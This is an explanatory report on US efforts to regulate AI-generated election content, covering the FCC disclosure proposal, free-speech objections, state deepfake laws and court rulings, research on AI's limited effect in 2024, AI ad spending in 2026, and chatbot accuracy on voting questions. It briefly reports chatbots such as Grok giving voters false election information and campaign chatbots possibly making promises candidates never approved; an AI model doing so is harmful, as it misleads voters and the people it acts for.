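If promises fail, the government can make them compulsory. American free-speech groups argued against doing so in the summer of 2024, when the FCC proposed a disclosure rule. The FCC's *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) would require radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the law firm Pillsbury explained, the station would air a disclosure just before or during the ad and record it in a public file. The rule would cover ads about issues as well as candidates.

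The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2024) filed a long First Amendment objection. Freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, and the Supreme Court protects people from having to state facts as well as opinions. A rule that applies only to political ads also singles out speech by its subject. FIRE argued that, for both reasons, courts should apply strict scrutiny, a test that few restrictions on speech survive. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

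FIRE expected the rule to fail an easier test too, because the FCC had not shown that AI in broadcast ads was harming voters or that a label would help them. An ad that used AI to translate a candidate's message into Spanish would carry the same notice as one that used it to fabricate a confession. Viewers would probably take the notice as an admission of deceit, so it would penalise honest campaigns without helping viewers identify false ads.

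The FCC's definition made this worse. It covered depictions of people or events "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system". Read literally, that includes almost any ad edited on a computer. In its *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech asked whether a candidate who smoothed out wrinkles with a photo filter would need a disclaimer, and whether an obvious parody would. If the FCC meant something narrower, campaigns would have to guess what it was, and cautious ones would say less. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, made the same complaint about Photoshop and audio software.

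Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour" before an election. FIRE repeated Carr's prediction that campaigns would use the rule to file floods of complaints and silence opponents. It preferred the traditional remedy of answering a false ad with true speech, and expected press coverage of any candidate caught using a deepfake to help.

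Some of these objections apply only to a badly drafted rule. Legislators could limit a law to realistic deepfakes that falsely show a candidate's words or actions, and exempt satire and routine editing. Counter-speech is a weak remedy for a fake that appears the night before a vote, though FIRE fairly replied that the FCC had not shown its own procedures would be faster. The compelled-speech objection is harder to avoid through careful drafting, because every disclosure rule makes someone say something they would rather leave out.

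The First Amendment is also an obstacle to the transparency rules Benavidez wanted from lawmakers, even though they wouldn't tell platforms what to remove. Benavidez and Karr wrote in October that Congress "can and should" address the lack of federal rules requiring platforms to publish data about political ads. But FIRE pointed to a 2019 federal appeals court decision against a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish similar data. The judges objected that the law burdened platforms rather than the people who bought the ads. FIRE also quoted a 2024 ruling, in a case involving X, that even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

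### Benavidez's answer on censorship

Harris raised a version of this objection in the October 2024 radio interview, asking how to balance "blatant censorship" against the harm that lies can cause. Benavidez answered that companies should be "applying their policies", meaning the rules they had already written and promised to enforce. Doubting that the companies would do so in time, Benavidez also advised listeners to expect false claims while votes were counted, step away from their feeds and go for a walk.

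This is a good answer to the charge that moderation is censorship. The First Amendment restrains the government, and a company that enforces its published rules is using its own freedom to decide what to carry. In Free Press's comments to the Federal Trade Commission, Benavidez's colleagues Jenna Ruddock and Matthew Wood later cited the Supreme Court's view that moderation decisions are protected editorial judgments, and called government intervention in them "unwise and unlawful" (Free Press, 2025).

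The answer does not address an objection to legislation, because a company's right to apply its own rules doesn't settle whether the state may write rules for it. Harris had asked about platforms, so Benavidez had little reason to discuss mandates. If anything, the colleagues' argument strengthens the case against mandates. If the government may not interfere with moderation, it probably can't order platforms to review every ad by hand or restore their "Big Lie" policies, which would leave only demands for voluntary action.

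Benavidez's request in her answer is also more limited than those in the April letter. A company with no rule against deepfake ads, such as Meta, can run them while enforcing every rule it has.

### What became binding

The FCC's February 2024 ruling on AI voices in robocalls remained a narrow exception at the federal level. Public Citizen had asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, to apply an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. Truthout reported that this would have covered deceptive deepfakes without banning all AI in campaign ads. In August 2024 the FEC's Republican commissioners wrote that such a rule would exceed their authority, and its chairman, Sean Cooksey, ruled out new rules before the election, according to GZERO Media's *The FEC kicks AI down the road*.

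A week later, more than 40 groups, including Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO, urged the FCC to act instead, according to Common Dreams' *Civil Society Groups Back FCC Effort to Confront Deceptive Deepfakes*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2024) and Common Cause also filed comments asking the FCC to use its existing powers. Carr and FIRE, meanwhile, told the FCC to leave political disclosures to the FEC. Each agency thus had critics or members who thought it lacked the power to act.

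The FCC appears never to have adopted its rule, and a Senate Commerce Committee document shows that Carr, who dissented from it, has since become chairman. Adopting the rule would have done little to address Benavidez's main concern. S&P Global's *US broadcasters mull impact to political ads from FCC's AI effort* (2024) noted that the rule could not cover the internet or social media, where most AI-generated ads circulate.

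States did much more, and by July 2026, 31 of them had passed laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most require a disclaimer, commonly during the 90 days before an election. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive political deepfakes even with a disclaimer. Colorado requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and the time of creation. But these laws typically exempt platforms, the companies Benavidez wanted to change, and put duties on the people who make or distribute deepfakes.

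California tried to regulate both. One of its laws, AB 2839, restricted people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about elections. A federal judge blocked much of it in October 2024 after Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber, sued. A spokesman for Governor Gavin Newsom told Fortune (2024) that the state's deepfake laws protected democracy and left satire "alive and well". The court later struck the law down. It agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, for which the state had cited the New Hampshire robocall as evidence, but found that the law restricted too much speech, according to AEI, a think tank.

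The other law, AB 2655, came closer to Benavidez's concerns because it would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election. X challenged it, and Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii, Shanlyn Park, ruled for the satirical website The Babylon Bee against a law known as Act 191. The law made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). That is very broad, since most political satire aims to harm somebody's reputation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Park found the law discriminated by content and by speaker, and that she permanently barred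 its enforcement.

A ruling in Montana that September matters more for the April demands because it concerned disclosure. A political committee, Accountability in State Government, had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under a 2025 state law that required disclosures on deepfake campaign material, and the committee sued. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the court held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was probably too broad to survive strict scrutiny. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the state could not stop the committee from using AI-generated ads in that year's election.

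This preliminary order from one district court protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. Most state laws remain in force, although WashU Law's *Political Media* lists a First Amendment challenge to Minnesota's ban. If other courts follow Montana's in treating a label requirement as strictly as a ban, legislators will struggle to enact even the mildest of the coalition's AI demands. Platforms could still require advertisers to use the same label.

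## What AI-generated content did in 2024 and afterwards

FIRE had complained in 2024 that nobody had shown that AI in political ads harmed voters. After the election, several researchers looked for the harm, and most found less than the warnings had predicted. In *‘Not the AI election’*, a December review for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) reported that false claims about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines spread widely, but mostly as text posts and as pictures or video taken out of context. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on elections and gave reasons to expect that influence to stay small.

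Saying that AI "affected" an election can mean that people made AI content, that voters saw it, that it changed how or whether they voted, or that it made them lose trust in real evidence. Researchers have counted AI content fairly often, but they know much less about how many people saw it and have almost no direct evidence about its effect on votes. Their evidence about trust comes from polls and a few experiments.

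### Content made

Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries. Meta published a count for its own platforms, and the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts published one of its own work. The News Literacy Project tracked false election claims in the United States. Researchers in India examined the viral messages in a collection of two million from WhatsApp.

| Source of the count | Items in the count | AI share |
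|---|---|---|
| Meta, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the 2024 elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| News Literacy Project, US | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Indian WhatsApp study | 1,858 viral messages | About 1% |
| Bangladeshi estimate | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |

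All but one of these counts depend on what somebody chose to check, and all of them count every item equally, however many people saw it. They probably also miss most AI-written text, because a false post written by a chatbot looks like any other false post. Meta's figure, as Tuquero quotes Clegg, compares AI content on "elections, politics and social topics" with all fact-checked misinformation, so if "all" included other subjects, such as health hoaxes, AI's share of political falsehoods was higher. Still, the Indian researchers selected messages by how far they had spread, not by what fact-checkers had picked, and also got a figure of about one percent.

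Much of the AI-generated content was not meant to deceive anyone. Researchers at Purdue University built a database of political deepfakes and found that most were satire, followed by deepfakes meant to damage someone's reputation and then by entertainment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed cases of AI use in elections worldwide that the magazine WIRED had collected. They judged that half of the uses weren't deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

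Some uses were plainly deceptive. The New Hampshire robocall remains the clearest attempt at voter suppression, and Tuquero thought it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Before the vote, Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* had warned of last-minute fakes designed to keep people at home. Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, told Tuquero there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" misleading voters about polling places.

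AI also gave voters false information without anyone intending it. Clapman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information* that X's chatbot Grok wrongly told users that Kamala Harris could not move to the top of the Democratic ticket. In February 2024, the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study had asked five AI models election questions and found the answers often inaccurate and sometimes harmful.

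Misleading ads were common in 2024, but few seem to have used AI. Researchers who searched Meta's and Google's ad archives by hand found no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the general election.

Fake news stories did not need AI either. In one that PolitiFact traced to a disreputable website, a woman said on video that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. The video was staged, not deepfaked, and analysts tied it to a Russian network they call Storm-1516. Benavidez had listed fake news stories and deepfakes as separate threats in 2023, and this story fits the first category. US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI had sped up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

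The best-known AI images of the campaign illustrated a false claim by Donald Trump and JD Vance that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. After the two men made the claim, AI pictures of threatened animals spread widely on social media. PolitiFact found that Meta's AI tool would readily make pictures to support the story.

### Content seen

Simon and Altay argue that attention was always scarcer than false content. Anybody could already crop a photo, slow down a video or make something up, and most of the results went unnoticed. A tool that produces more false content faster helps little if the audience has no more time to look at it. They also argue that people who look at a lot of false content mostly seek it out because it suits what they already believe. Researchers who study exposure have found that these people are concentrated in a small, highly motivated fringe.

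This is a serious objection to the first step of Benavidez's argument, that free and fast tools would make disinformation worse. If deceivers already had all the material they could use, cheaper production would save them money but wouldn't necessarily get them a larger audience.

There is little data on how much AI-generated election content people saw. *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, from the Integrity Institute, cites a survey in which 47 percent of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was such content. That figure reflects suspicion as much as exposure, since people mistake real pictures for AI and AI pictures for real ones. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College studied AI images in the 2024 campaign and found that they spread less than traditional memes. He told Tuquero that accounts with large followings used AI less on platforms such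 as Instagram. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute counted just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 general election. The platforms could settle much of this by releasing their records of what each user saw, the sort of data Benavidez wanted them to disclose.

### Votes changed

Simon and Altay's argument about votes relies mainly on research into ordinary campaigning. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. They found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate, and nine experiments of their own gave the same result. In another study, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months. The effects on turnout were small but distinguishable from zero. A third team removed political ads from some people's Facebook and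 Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or views of the candidates.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but that tailoring them to each person worked no better than using generic ones. Conversations with chatbots look more promising, since in experiments they have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and changed their opinions on other subjects. But the researchers paid participants to have those conversations, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to have them without being paid.

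Simon and Altay also doubt that realism matters much. A blurry phone video from the BBC convinces more people than a flawless one from a stranger, because viewers rely on the source. A fake audio recording in Slovakia shows how hard it is to prove that realistic fakes matter much. It suggested that a pro-European candidate was rigging the vote and went viral two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, which the pro-Russian side won. Two researchers who studied the case thought existing distrust and pro-Russian feeling explained both the result and the recording's popularity.

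None of this research measured how AI content affected votes in 2024, so the conclusion is an inference from the weakness of other kinds of persuasion. The inference is good for ads that try to change someone's mind about a candidate, but weaker for voter suppression, because a caller who gives the wrong polling date doesn't have to change anyone's political opinions. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there would have been gaps between polls and results. That probably holds for millions of votes, but a shift of a few thousand in a close state would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error. They acknowledge that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

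The effect may also have been small because the precautions worked. Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, OpenAI banned campaigns from using its tools, and both companies' image generators rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of leading candidates. Schiff believed that these measures, new state laws and public warnings had all mattered, but this can't be tested because the election can't be rerun without them. However, deceivers did so well with old methods that many may never have wanted AI.

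### Trust lost

AI can also help liars deny real evidence, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a crowd of Harris supporters. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own photographs. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, also blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum.

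Such cases show that politicians use the excuse. It is less clear whether voters believe it, and Simon and Altay found only limited evidence that it works. They cite a small German experiment in which people who watched deepfakes rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that the videos were fake. Polls mostly measure how worried people are. In a March 2026 Marist survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85 percent of Americans expected AI political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

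Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in elections. One analysis they cite, covering 194,000 people in 40 countries, found that people are good at spotting false news but too suspicious of true news. If so, general warnings about fakes may make people distrust true news even more. This concern also applies to Benavidez's campaign, though more to its talk of deepfakes than to its complaints about layoffs.

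### Distribution or creation

Before the election, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) argued in *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* that the leading technological threat was social media platforms' ability to distribute false content, rather than AI's ability to create it. The paper was published in the same month as the Munich accord.

Barrett and colleagues supported this with figures more informative than Benavidez's total of 40,000 layoffs. Meta built an elections team of more than 300 people for 2020 and cut it to 60 by the November 2022 midterms. Musk dismissed about 80 percent of X's staff by spring 2023, and said of its election-integrity team that September, "Yeah, they're gone." Meta answered that many employees without "elections" in their job titles still worked on the subject. Barrett and colleagues blamed the cuts mainly on falling advertising revenue after years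 of over-hiring. Their first recommendation was for platforms to hire many more human moderators and employ them directly instead of through cheap contractors. After the election, Barrett told Tuquero that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters".

Benavidez largely agreed with this order of priorities. *Big Tech Backslide* had dealt mostly with staffing, rules and advertising, and most of Benavidez's remedies would apply equally to lies written without AI. The claims that platforms had dropped policies, dismissed staff, sold ads containing lies and withheld data from researchers therefore hold even if AI changed nothing in 2024. So does the case for holding public figures to the same rules as everyone else, one of the coalition's April demands. Trump repeatedly told huge audiences that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and by October more than half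 of Americans told pollsters they were worried about noncitizens voting.

But some of the sceptics' evidence also counts against the part of Benavidez's argument about platforms. If hundreds of ads barely move a voter, a personalised feed of false posts may not move many either, whether people or AI made them. The evidence most weakens her claim of "laser-like precision", because research gives little support to the idea that finely targeted messages are especially persuasive. However, a lie that leaves 99.9 percent of its audience unmoved can still lead a few people to threaten or attack an election official, and studies of average persuasion would not detect that effect.

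Benavidez made these arguments before the 2024 results were in. Later statements by Benavidez on AI and elections are hard to find, so it is unclear whether they would now give AI more or less weight.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

AI was rare in political ads in 2024 but common in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 AI ads by May 2026 and 164 by early September. By 11 October it had found 220, on which more than $137 million had been spent, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The group had detected under $50,000 of such spending in 2024. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a count by the journalism institute Poynter of $187 million, over 3,000 times the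 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups had placed 90 percent of the ads.

According to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the group's staff find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in the ads they already track. They then use a commercial estimate of what the sponsor spent on airing each one. The group calls its total an undercount, since nobody can spot every use of AI. But the total includes the full cost of an ad even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. The multiple of 3,000 is also high in large part because the starting figure was tiny. For comparison, Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts ad spending in US Senate races at about $463 million for the two weeks to 11 October alone.

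More than 70 percent of the 220 videos carried no notice that they used AI. The true share is probably higher, because the group finds AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers, so ads without them are easier to miss. Most of these sponsors were not necessarily breaking a law, because no federal rule required a notice and state laws differ in what they cover.

Several of the ads were the kind people had feared in 2024. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. A conservative nonprofit showed Talarico in a dress, singing a *Sound of Music* parody about transgender children. Tuquero's *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026) reported that this ad drew millions of views. Democrats also used AI, but less often. Axios' *An explosion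 of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Jasmine Crockett, also in Texas, used it to enlarge a crowd in one ad.

Another Talarico ad shows how little a disclosure rule can accomplish. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had an AI Talarico read out the real Talarico's years-old social media posts and murmur "So true". According to *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, the words "AI-generated" appeared on screen. The label was accurate and the posts were real, but Talarico had never made the video or added the approving comment. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false content may influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI.

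The warnings of 2024 about what AI content would be made now look early rather than wrong. Benavidez warned in 2023 of deepfakes that mislead voters about candidates and their positions, and by 2026 campaigns and their allies had spent well over $100 million on AI ads, some of them deepfakes of this kind. The surge also weakens one of Simon and Altay's arguments, that habit and lack of know-how would keep campaigns from using AI for much beyond drafting emails. It doesn't weaken their evidence on persuasion. The spending shows that sponsors bought an audience and thought it worth the price, but campaigns have long paid for ads that experiments find nearly useless. Ads from 2026 also can't show that AI content had an undetected effect in 2024.

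Many of the sponsors were candidates, parties and established political groups, unlike the shadowy deceivers described in many earlier warnings. They bought airtime, some of it on broadcast television, which social media platforms don't control. Human review before publication would have given platforms a chance to stop online ads containing the invented speeches, provided their rules forbade such ads.

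### Chatbots as a source of voting information

By 2026, voters could also get false information by asking chatbots about elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and even recommending candidates. The Munich accord had left out AI-generated text, whereas the coalition that Free Press organised had asked companies to adopt election rules for their own AI products.

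Only 8 percent of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, but that is still millions of people. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research on what these users ask and what answers they get. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that people wanted facts, such as the date of the election, far more often than advice on whom to vote for. Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on voter eligibility and on when, where and how to vote. The answers were generally right about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center found that six chatbots did well at rejecting election conspiracy theories.

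These results are much better than the Proof News findings of February 2024, although the two teams used different questions and models. An error rate of 5 to 8 percent is low for a casual question, but one wrong answer about a polling date can keep someone from voting. Campaigns have also begun using chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that the software may make promises the candidate never approved.

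Greene also found that the models were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Benavidez had demanded moderation staff for languages other than English, and Spanish-speaking voters now face a similar gap when they ask a chatbot how to vote.
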